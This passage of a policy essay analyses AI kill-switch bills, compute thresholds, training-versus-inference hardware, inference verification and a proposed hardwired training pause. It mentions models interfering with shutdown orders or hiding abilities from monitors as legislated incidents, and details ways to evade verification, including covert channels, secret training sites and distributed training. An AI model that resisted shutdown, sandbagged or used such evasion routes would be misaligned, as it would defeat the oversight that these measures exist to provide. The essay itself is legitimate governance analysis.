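Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have since tried to give the government or the companies a proper off-switch. They introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July, the same week as OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face.

On the same day, Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a longer bill on frontier developers that includes an emergency power.

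| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, emergency power |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Which models | Trained with compute worth over $100 million | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| When | After a "covered incident" | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| What it can stop | Inference and access to the model | Development, deployment or internal use |
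| Highest civil penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

The Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that offer such a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. They would have to be able to stop inference, suspend particular users and shut the model down, and they would have to report incidents within 15 days. The department would also have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", with steps such as throttling a model or returning to an earlier version. The phrase closely matches the one O'Brien and colleagues used three years earlier.

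A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights, and the department would check that it had obeyed. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile.

Covered incidents under the Kill Switch Act include a model interfering with an instruction to shut down or hiding its abilities from a monitor, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test, so a company could argue that a similar incident didn't count, even though the victim was real. The bill also seems to exclude a model that a company uses only internally, because the company would not be offering it to anyone. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledges that the bill as written would not affect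 open models.

The FRONTIER Act covers more of a model's lifecycle. Its emergency power extends to training runs, so it serves both sides of the debate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as helping with a weapon or evading its developer's control.

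If the danger were urgent enough, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without warning the developer. It would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, but courts could not review a provisional order on its own, except on constitutional grounds. A government could misuse this much power over a private company. The main safeguards are the time limits and the duty to notify Congress within three days.

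An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted together with them, but not someone unconnected to them who had downloaded or stolen the weights. The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like the one about Fable 5 would have to rest on different grounds or go through the Act's procedure.

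Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, a simpler proposal, would require a kill switch on any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

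Paul's worry about disruption is reasonable, because a shutdown could affect hospitals and utilities that depend on a model. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by letting the department consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure. Kennedy's bill has the larger weakness, because it leaves the decision to the company, which has the most to lose from a shutdown.

None of these bills had made much progress by September. LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. The Kill Switch Act also went to committee, and Paul's objection prevented the quick vote Kennedy wanted but left the bill pending. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party's plans for AI as still unclear. Any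 bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### An illustration of the choice

To compare the two priorities, suppose that a catastrophe happens only if someone trains a dangerous model and containment of that model then fails. The risk is the chance that someone trains such a model, multiplied by the chance that containment fails once it has been trained.

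| Illustration | Dangerous model trained | Containment then fails | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Better prevention | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |
| Better containment | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Both | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |

In this example, lowering the chance of a dangerous training run from 20% to 15% reduces the overall risk more than lowering the chance that containment fails from 90% to 75%. The overall risk is the product of the two chances, so it falls by a quarter in the first case and by only a sixth in the second. To match prevention, the chance that containment fails would have to drop to 67.5%.

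This result depends on the pessimistic starting point. If containment failed only 30% of the time, the initial risk would be 6%. Reducing the chance of a dangerous training run by the same five points would lower the risk to 4.5%, while reducing the chance of containment failure by fifteen points would halve it to 3%. People who expect containment to almost always fail therefore have a reason to prefer prevention, while those who think it usually works have a reason to improve it further.

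However, the choice also depends on the burden each policy imposes. In the original example, prevention lowers the risk by 4.5 points and containment by 3, so prevention is the better choice unless its burden is more than one and a half times as large. It easily could be, since prevention might require a treaty with China and the loss of useful models, while containment might begin with a domestic law and some engineering. Nobody has good estimates of either the burdens or the probabilities.

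The two failures may also be correlated. Suppose half of the 20% comes from companies that obey the law and half from secret projects. Containment fails for 80% of the companies' dangerous models and all the secret ones, which again gives a risk of 18%. A training limit that stops half the companies' dangerous runs, and none of the secret ones, lowers the risk to 14%. Off-switch laws alone, if they cut the companies' containment failures from 80% to 50%, lower it to 15%. Both together lower it to 12.5%, compared with 11.25% in the table, because both policies work on the same companies. Secret projects account for 10 of the remaining 12.5 points.

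One misjudgement could also cause both failures, because a regulator who wrongly believed a model was harmless would let the company train it and then see no reason to shut it down. This would be less likely if separate teams made the two decisions using separate evidence. To deal with the secret projects, governments would need intelligence work and chip tracking, which help with both priorities.

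## How much hardware training and running a model require

Barnett argues for prevention on the grounds that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a few can run it. Advocates of inference controls can cite the same difference, because a developer with 100,000 GPUs can run a huge number of copies as soon as training ends. Barnett's figures hold up fairly well for a single copy, but the total hardware a dangerous model needs depends on how many copies are running and how much work each one does.

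### Fitting one copy into memory

To run a model, a machine has to hold the weights in the fast memory attached to its chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the memory of two recent Nvidia racks, each of which links 72 GPUs. The GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes, or about 186 gigabytes per GPU, and the GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, or about 288 gigabytes per GPU. One terabyte of weights, Barnett's figure for the top open models, would fit on six of the GB200 rack's GPUs or four of the GB300's. An eight-GPU server with the GB300's memory per GPU would have more than a terabyte to spare.

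Operators can shrink the file further by storing each parameter less precisely. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so three GB200 GPUs could hold it.

In Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, which Barnett cites, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that each running instance of a frontier model takes a few dozen GPUs, compared with tens of thousands for training. These figures are less favourable to his argument. Many of the GPUs in use at the time had less memory, and the leading closed models may also be larger than the open ones, but their developers reveal little about how they are built. Depending on whose figures one uses, training takes between a few hundred and 25,000 times as many GPUs as running one copy, which is a large gap even at the low end.

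"One copy" is also a slightly misleading unit, because a server loads the weights once and then works on many tasks at the same time. Each task needs only a little more memory, to hold its text. Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A cluster at the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have 780 gigabytes left after loading the model, enough for about 170 tasks with 128,000 tokens each. The tasks would share the chips' computing power, so each might run slowly, but a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could still do the work of a sizeable team.

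### From one training run to many copies

Two approximations show how many copies the training hardware could run. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, set them out as follows:

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Inference compute per token ≈ 2 × N

N is the number of active parameters, those used for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which gives the 2. Training also requires working backwards through the network to adjust the parameters. This takes about twice as much computation as processing the token, which brings the total to 6.

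Dividing the first formula by the second gives 3D. The compute used to train a model could therefore process three times as many tokens as the training data contained, whatever the model's size. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens over 90 days. The same chips could process 60 trillion tokens in another 90 days, or about 7.7 million per second. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens per second, the chips could run about 154,000 copies at once.

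This is an upper bound, because chips do inference less efficiently than training. Training processes large numbers of tokens in parallel. Meta's Llama 3.1 run reached 38–43% of the theoretical peak speed of its 16,000 H100s, according to the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. When generating text, a model produces one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation for a GB200 rack with a single user, fetching the weights for 1,000 tokens takes 868 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than one millisecond. Serving about 870 users at once would take only one and a half times as long, so commercial providers process many users' requests together. A single copy serving one user wastes nearly all of its chips' computing power, though this matters little to someone who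 needs only one copy.

The estimate of 154,000 copies also leaves out the compute used for reading. A copy that reads eight tokens for every one it writes uses nine times as much compute, so the same chips could support only about 17,000 copies. An agent that works through long documents or large bodies of code might read 128 tokens for each one it writes, which would reduce the number to about 1,200. A server that stored what it had already read could support more copies.

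Other changes would raise the estimate. Developers often run models at lower precision than they used in training, and chips do low-precision arithmetic faster. The training formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, which reportedly took about as much compute as pre-training for xAI's Grok 4. A developer that doubled its chips to fit both stages into the same 90 days could run twice as many copies afterwards.

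Dario Amodei has estimated that a training cluster could run millions of copies of a model. Much of the difference between his estimate and the calculation could be explained by each copy running more slowly, since the calculation gives 1.5 million copies at five tokens a second.

Epoch AI calibrated its estimates of real performance against 111 test runs. It estimates that a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, the average across both kinds of rack falls to roughly 10,000 tokens a second. If each copy runs at 50 tokens a second, one rack could support about 8,000 copies on short tasks or about 200 on long ones. A population of 154,000 copies would therefore need about 20 racks for short tasks, or about 770 racks, with some 55,000 GPUs, for long ones.

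A single copy of a model is hard to stop because it fits on hardware that nobody monitors, while a large population of copies doing long and complicated work needs as many chips as a large data centre holds. Authorities could find a site of that size, but 20 racks are much easier to overlook, and the operator could also divide the population among many small sites. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI compute at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so even 100,000 would be only half a percent of the total.

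Hardware's capacity to run models is also growing faster than its raw speed. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Inference depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, which FLOP per second doesn't measure. If a regulator defined small clusters by arithmetic speed alone, clusters under the same limit would be able to run more copies of a model over time.

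### How quickly training gets cheaper

Ansari's figure of a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability is at the low end of the 3× to 60× range that Barnett cites. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite 2× to 6×. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes log 10 / log r years.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
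|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 13 months |

At 3×, a threshold set with a tenfold safety margin would lose that margin in about two years. At 60×, the margin might be gone before officials had finished their first review. The highest estimate comes from a blog post by Barnett's colleague Aaron Scher about "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly developers can match a capability that others already have. Followers can learn from published methods and from the leaders' models, so they may well improve faster than the leaders. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for a training limit because it determines how soon many others could build a model that only one company can build today.

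Regulators can respond by lowering the compute threshold, but this works only in data centres that someone monitors. It does little once a dangerous model can be trained on a cluster too small to monitor.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 GPUs and 90 days to train. Even if chips didn't improve, 16 GPUs could do the same job in 90 days after about eight years of progress at 3× a year, or a little over two years at 60×. The case for prevention depends on training a model taking far more hardware than running it, and by then most of that difference would be gone. Barnett thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if progress went on long enough, for example to the point where a single consumer GPU could train such a model. The draft treaty's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this.

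Regulators also face pressure to raise thresholds. As developers spend more on training, more models exceed any fixed limit, and Epoch AI points out that regulators must either deal with all of them or raise the limit. A regulator who wants to cover only the few most capable models would raise it over time, while one who wants to stop a particular dangerous capability would have to lower it. The EU's threshold has the first purpose and the draft treaty's ceiling has the second, so one is not simply a stricter version of the other.

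Distributed training could close the gap sooner. If developers learned to train one model across many small clusters, they would still need a lot of compute but not a large site. About eight unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s could together reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, if splitting the training across them caused no loss of efficiency. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. He concedes that competent adversaries might evade detection by internet providers, and smaller clusters would mean more intrusive inspections.

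### More compute for each answer

Inference scaling can also weaken a training limit. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes two uses of the extra compute, which have quite different consequences for governance. A developer can use it in deployment to give a better answer to a user's request, or during training to produce better material for a model to learn from.

For deployment, Ord's earlier paper, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb, which amounts to:

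Effective training compute ≈ C × R^0.7

C is the compute that trained the model and R is the factor by which the user increases inference. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much compute on each answer should perform like one trained with about 10^27. The exponent is uncertain. The studies behind it suggest that ten times the inference has the same effect as about three to ten times the pre-training, so the result could be from 10^26 to 10^28. By the same rule, a model at the treaty's ceiling would need only about 27 times the usual inference to match one at the EU's threshold of 10^25.

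Ord expects people to use much more computation per task first on a small number of important tasks, because the cost depends on how often they do it. Multiplying the work for an ordinary 1,000-token answer by 10,000 would require 10 million tokens. At Epoch AI's estimated speeds, one rack running Kimi K2.6 could produce that many in between 25 seconds and about 15 minutes, if the model could divide the work into parallel attempts. A single chain of reasoning of that length would take more than two days at 50 tokens a second, but that delay would not deter someone trying to design a weapon.

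But to produce a million such answers in twelve days, an operator would need between about 25 and 1,000 racks, depending on how much text the model had to keep in view. Barnett hopes that dangerous inference scaling may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. These figures support that hope for uses that need a great many answers, such as automating AI research, but not for asking a few questions about a pathogen. Ord also notes that inference scaling increases the number of models that could be misused in this second way.

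When a model is used at scale, heavier inference makes control over hardware more valuable, because whoever controls large amounts of inference hardware controls much of what the model can do. If each copy needs a hundred times as much compute, the training cluster that could have run 154,000 copies can run only about 1,540. The first AI systems to match people at a job might then cost more than those people's wages, which would give governments some time to study the systems before they spread. A thief who stole the weights would save the cost of training but would still have to pay for inference.

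However, Ord doesn't expect that hardware to stay in a few places. Training works best when all the chips are together, but a company can spread inference over many locations and suppliers. He therefore thinks data-centre monitoring, customer checks and export controls would become less effective at limiting the spread of AI. This partly offsets the benefit for the backstop view. A government would have leverage over the total supply of chips, but it would need to know who was renting them at many sites, including sites too small for frontier training.

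### Do the gains level off?

Ord writes that performance often plateaus after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and that developers need substantial research and engineering to get past the plateau. A model from the GPT-4 generation might be unable to use most of the extra compute if it were given 100,000 times its usual inference compute. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that developers can usually trade training compute for inference compute only over a few orders of magnitude. If this continues to hold, a low enough cap on training compute would still limit what people could do with models trained under it.

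But the amount of compute at which performance plateaus is rising. In results from late 2024, OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, and o3's performance was still improving.

*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi), a poster at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives a clearer example of a threshold that missed a capable model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. A developer could therefore stay below the European threshold and still match a leading model of the time, although R1 would have exceeded the draft treaty's lower ceiling. The example doesn't isolate the effect of inference, because DeepSeek had also trained R1 to reason.

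Caparelli Piochi also reports that smaller models with extended reasoning can beat models fourteen times larger at standard settings. By Ord's rule, making up a fourteenfold difference in training compute would take about 43 times as much inference compute, which is well within the range where he expects gains to continue. The comparison is inexact because a model's size is only one part of its training compute.

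The evidence from 2026 is stronger on how much inference people use than on when more of it stops helping. Epoch AI found in May that AI providers were processing about ten times as many tokens each year, though some of this growth came from more customers and cheaper models. An AI agent can call a model hundreds of times for one task, with long reasoning each time. Customers would be unlikely to pay for so many calls if they gained nothing, but their spending is little evidence of whether a weak model could do what a strong one can.

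There are signs of limits too. Epoch AI's *Publications* page summarises a test from November 2026 in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real work from Epoch AI's staff. None met its standard for an employee, though inference may not have been the limiting factor. The plateaus seem real but too changeable for a regulator to rely on. A ceiling that allows for the best methods of 2026 might not allow for those of 2028, and the models trained under it would still exist.

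Ord became less critical of thresholds during 2025. In February he wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach. By October he thought it complicated thresholds but did not necessarily make them useless, because the most capable models would probably still be those that took a lot of compute to train, and they also benefit from extra inference. He suggests a rule that would cover models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower limit, perhaps 10^24, if their developers had trained them to use a lot of inference. This would be harder to apply than a single number, because officials would have to judge what the later training was for.

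The other possible fix is testing. Ord wants regulators to assess models with a large inference budget, and Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the highest budget they allow and run dangerous-capability tests at that level. This would work for models that companies run on their own machines, but once a model's weights are public, users can choose a higher budget than anyone tested.

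### Inference inside training

Developers can use extra inference during training to make a model that is better even when it answers quickly. The simplest method is to run a model at length on many problems, keep the best solutions and train a new model on them. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

Developers can also repeat the process, which Ord calls iterated distillation and amplification. For example, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero started with a network that suggested moves and judged positions. The program then played 25,000 games against itself, using the network thousands of times per move to search through possible continuations. This search made it play much better than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, which made the next search stronger,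 and repeated the cycle.

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, the final network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional, so much of the ability that had once required a lot of inference was now in the weights.

Nobody knows whether this would work as well for language models. Ord writes that it could fail if the gains run out quickly, or if each round needs a larger model or takes too long. In October 2025 he saw no sign that a leading company had made it work. Most of the tasks that matter for AI risk also lack Go's clear rules and definite winner.

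Training thresholds work better for this kind of inference scaling. The EU counts the inference a developer uses to generate training data, so that inference brings a model closer to the threshold. The gap between the hardware needed to train a model and the hardware needed to run it also returns in full, because the developer runs an enormous amount of inference once and ends up with weights that a few GPUs can run. This favours the training-first view, whereas heavy inference in deployment gives governments more to control after a model exists.

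Enforcement could still be difficult. A developer can generate the training data at many sites, so inspectors who looked only at the final training run would miss most of the compute. Each round might also take much less time than a new pre-training run, and the improved model could stay inside the company. Ord worries that the public and policymakers would then not know how capable the best models were or whether progress was speeding up. The EU expects developers to give notice when a run is going to cross its threshold. This helps a little, but regulators learn only how much compute a developer is using, not what the model has learned to do. Ord would therefore require companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

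## Whether chips can be allowed to run models but not to train them

It costs much less to limit training if people can keep using existing models. Chip stocks fell when Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, with Nvidia losing 3% and Intel 6%. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), analysts thought current models could keep serving customers during a pause, and Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown". He was assuming that regulators could stop training without interrupting those services. If inspectors can't tell whether a data centre is running models for customers or training a new one, they have to shut down both kinds of data centre or trust the owner.

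American chip controls on China show what happens when a government restricts hardware regardless of its use. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, described acute short-term pressure on model training and data-centre construction. It also reports that the founder of an education company said the effect on firms that build AI into their products had been minimal. A shortage would plausibly affect training first because training needs far more hardware, but these are two people's impressions from the first weeks of a new restriction.

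The simplest rule would make companies use all their compute to run models for outside customers, though someone would still have to check what the chips are doing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests this rule as a stopgap while governments prepare something better.

### How the two workloads differ

In a training run, thousands of chips work on the same model. After each batch of data they exchange gradients, the numbers used to update each parameter. A full set of gradients can be as large as the model. Cables between server racks carry around 400 gigabytes a second for this purpose. Copies of a finished model have little to exchange with each other, since a customer sends in text and gets text back.

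Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed about 480 trillion tokens a month. For a rack with the computing power of 100 H100s, that is about 6,000 tokens, or 25 kilobytes of text, a second. Inspectors could therefore limit each rack to 100 kilobytes a second, a four-millionth of what the fast cables carry, and ordinary text services would on average still fit within the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a similar limit on groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need physical access to the machines but would not have to see any code.

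Some racks need far more than the average, though. Epoch AI estimates that a rack running Kimi K2.6 on short tasks can process 400,000 tokens a second, or more than a megabyte of text. A limit of 100 kilobytes would severely slow that rack, and services that handle images or video need far more. Raising the limit for them would also give cheaters more room to train models.

Memory use can also help distinguish training from running a model, because a server that trains a model has to hold gradients and other working data as well as the weights, and it keeps producing new versions of the weights. Electricity use is less helpful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it difficult to classify workloads by power consumption when the owner is a state trying to disguise them.

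### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

These differences are clearest in pre-training. They are less clear in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which are inference. A chip does the same work whether the answer goes to a customer or into a training set, so Ord's distinction between inference for deployment and inference for training cannot be detected from a single chip.

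A developer could get around a ban on training by having a model attempt tasks in its declared data centres, then using those attempts to adjust the model's weights at a secret site. The secret site might need only about 5% of the developer's compute, because most attempts teach a model very little and can be discarded. Intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15%, so the agencies could easily miss 5% of a country's chips.

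The scheme is awkward because the declared servers need new weights every time the model improves, and the attempts have to get out past the inspectors. At 100 kilobytes a second, even a 3-gigabyte model would take more than eight hours to load. Developers currently update models every few minutes during reinforcement learning, though they could probably manage with less frequent updates.

### How inspectors would check inference

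To begin inference verification, the developer tells inspectors which model and software it is running and gives them access to both, perhaps inside a secure facility that both sides trust.

Inspectors then attach devices to the cables to record what goes into and out of each server. They rerun a random sample of the recorded requests on the declared model and compare the results with the recorded outputs. If 1% of the outputs were fake and the comparison were exact, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching at least one fake in a sample of 300.

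The same model can give slightly different results on different chips, so the comparison isn't exact. In existing prototypes, around 1% of the output can differ without arousing suspicion. Someone cheating could use that 1% to hide data, a technique engineers call a covert channel. Checking a larger sample does not solve this, because inspectors would find more innocent mismatches too.

Inspectors also can't tell from recomputation what else a server was doing between requests. The last step is therefore to add up the computation that the declared requests needed and compare it with what the hardware could have done. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and its owner can account for 95% of their time. At half of peak speed, the remaining 5% could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, nearly twenty times the draft treaty's ceiling on new training. Inspectors would still need the limits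 on communication, which make it hard to use spare capacity scattered across the racks to train one model.

### The thresholds for slowing training

With traffic limited and a sample of outputs recomputed, a developer could probably continue reinforcement learning at close to its normal efficiency. Any one of three further conditions would probably make this impractical with today's algorithms:

| Condition | Why it would work |
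|---|---|
| Inspectors account for over 95% of computation (or of memory) | The unexplained remainder adds little to the chips a cheat may already have hidden elsewhere |
| Inspectors wipe the servers' memory every few minutes | A cheat cannot reload a secret model through the slow connection before the next wipe |
| The covert channel carries less than 0.01% of output | Too few attempts reach the secret site to train on |

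These figures are rough judgements rather than test results. The 95% condition could be awkward for commercial providers because demand for their services varies through the day. They would have to fill the quiet hours with dummy calculations that inspectors could check, or turn chips off.

To wipe a server, inspectors could make it fill its memory with random data and then immediately demand randomly chosen pieces back. A server that had kept other data would be missing some of the random data. The test has to be extremely thorough to catch a small secret model. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has about 19 terabytes of memory, and a one-gigabyte model would take up 0.005% of it.

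Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a system that meets any of the three conditions. The covert channel in known prototypes has about a hundred times too much bandwidth, although accounting for memory and recomputing outputs more accurately both look achievable. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician whose proposal depends on such tools, told Nautilus that they are still in development and will probably take some time to become solid.

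Limits on communication between chips, if they worked, would delay training for perhaps a year or more, until developers found methods that needed less communication. Such methods may well exist. Developers can already train parts of a model separately and merge them occasionally, and they could learn a lot about algorithms from thousands of small experiments that each fit on one rack. If AI systems were doing the research, the delay might be much shorter.

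People could do some of the checking instead of devices. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a scheme in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. An inspector who can read the engineers' messages has a good chance of noticing a secret training project, whatever algorithm it uses. The drawback is that a rival country's inspectors see nearly everything. Neither inspectors nor devices can check a data centre that has been kept secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that its checks on chip use cannot rule out research being done in secret data centres and then used for training there.

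### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause", which would build the restriction into the chips themselves. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. States would register existing chips, monitor them with the kinds of checks described above, and phase them out as the new chips arrived. The pause would last about ten years.

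Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and a co-author of the proposal, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training requires. It could still run existing models very efficiently, but even a large number of these chips would be of no practical use for training.

Engineers have designed chips for inference before. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, announced in 2016, was one, and it had 30 times the performance per watt of contemporary GPUs, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). Another existing product, the Taalas HC1, has the weights of one model built into its circuits, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) credits it with ten times the performance of a GPU. These designs show that specialised chips can be fast, but a chip that is good at inference isn't necessarily bad at training. Nobody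 has yet had to build an inference chip that a determined government could not use for training.

A secret project training a model with reinforcement learning could use inference-only chips to generate attempts if those chips accepted any weights, and it would then need far fewer training-capable chips. Chips with fixed weights could not load the improved versions of the model. The project could still collect answers from the approved model and train another model to imitate it, but that is a much less effective way to move beyond the frontier.

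### How long it could last

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in Mint that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The current scale of training favours a pause. According to Fithian, OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and anyone breaking the pause to advance the frontier would need more than that.

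Suppose the worry is a model that would take ten times as much compute to train as Astra, which means a million of the same chips running for the same period. The table shows how many chips a secret project would need at different rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 328,000 | 107,000 |
| 1.5× | 132,000 | 17,000 |
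| 2× | 31,000 | 980 |
| 3× | 4,100 | 17 |

At Ansari's rate of 3×, the project would shrink to about the size of the draft treaty's smallest monitored cluster by the tenth year, while at 1.5× it would still need a large data centre. A ten-year pause therefore seems plausible only if progress in algorithms slows a lot. It probably would slow, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and could no longer test their ideas in frontier runs, but nobody knows by how much. The draft treaty's restrictions on research seem much more necessary for a ten-year pause than for a two-year one.

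The forum post *is a pause enforceable new paper out* suggests that every policy of this sort may have a breakdown point, a size below which governments can no longer police training runs. The study it announces, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), gives a more optimistic picture of controls on chip supply. It finds that smuggling gets easier as the number of chips required falls, but that there is no particular cluster size at which the controls fail.

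Stopping production also reduces two problems with ordinary pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if factories keep making chips during a pause that everyone obeys, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner. Owners could also use the accumulated chips to catch up very quickly once the pause ended. A pause can still reduce total risk. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a twelve-month pause does so if it begins at the start, but increases total risk if it begins after about the thirteenth month. Under a hardwired pause, both problems would be smaller because the stock of training-capable chips would shrink every year.

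### Evasion

The proposal's greatest strength is the concentrated supply chain for chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship. ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* says that three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and concludes that a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. Barnett notes that a manufacturing method that did not need such enormous factories would change this, but he calls the possibility speculative.

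Existing chips are a bigger problem. Fithian argues that they leave long paper trails because companies declare expensive equipment to reduce their taxes. These records should work well for tracking companies' chips, but they are little help against a government that buys chips for a secret programme and has no reason to leave honest records for foreign inspectors. Fithian wants to register "the vast majority" of chips, but at Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, a census that found 95% would miss a million. The missed chips would presumably be scattered among many owners, and a single government would find it hard to hide more than a fraction of them. That fraction might be too few for a frontier run early in the pause but plenty later on.

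For the first years, then, the hardwired pause depends on monitoring millions of chips that can still train models, with tools that are not ready. The proposal still has some use, because the chips need the most monitoring when a violation also requires the most hardware. However, inference-only chips are not a substitute for work on inference verification.

China could also refuse to join. The proposal assumes that both China and the United States want to pause if each can verify the other's compliance. Fithian says China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone and is still far from producing the whole supply chain itself, so others could slow it down a lot. But slowing China down would not stop it, and Alibaba says it is already training its next models on its own chips.

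Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that any treaty would hold, and argues that American security guarantees did far more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop allies from building nuclear weapons. That is a fair point about why states comply, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to work without a dominant supplier like ASML, since suppliers in several rival countries can make parts for uranium centrifuges.

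### What it would cost

The economic case for allowing chips to run models but not train them is that people would keep the benefits of the AI they already have. Chips built for one model might also make it cheaper to run. Companies have had little reason to buy such chips because a better model arrives every few months, but a pause in training new models would change that. Owners would lose some of the value of their old chips, but they usually replace AI hardware every few years anyway, so retiring the chips gradually would cost less than retiring them abruptly.

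The plan is meant to slow AI progress, but it would soften the slowdown with internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. The paper also warns that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrained them. A company whose model was built into millions of chips would be hard to compete with, particularly if nobody could train a rival.

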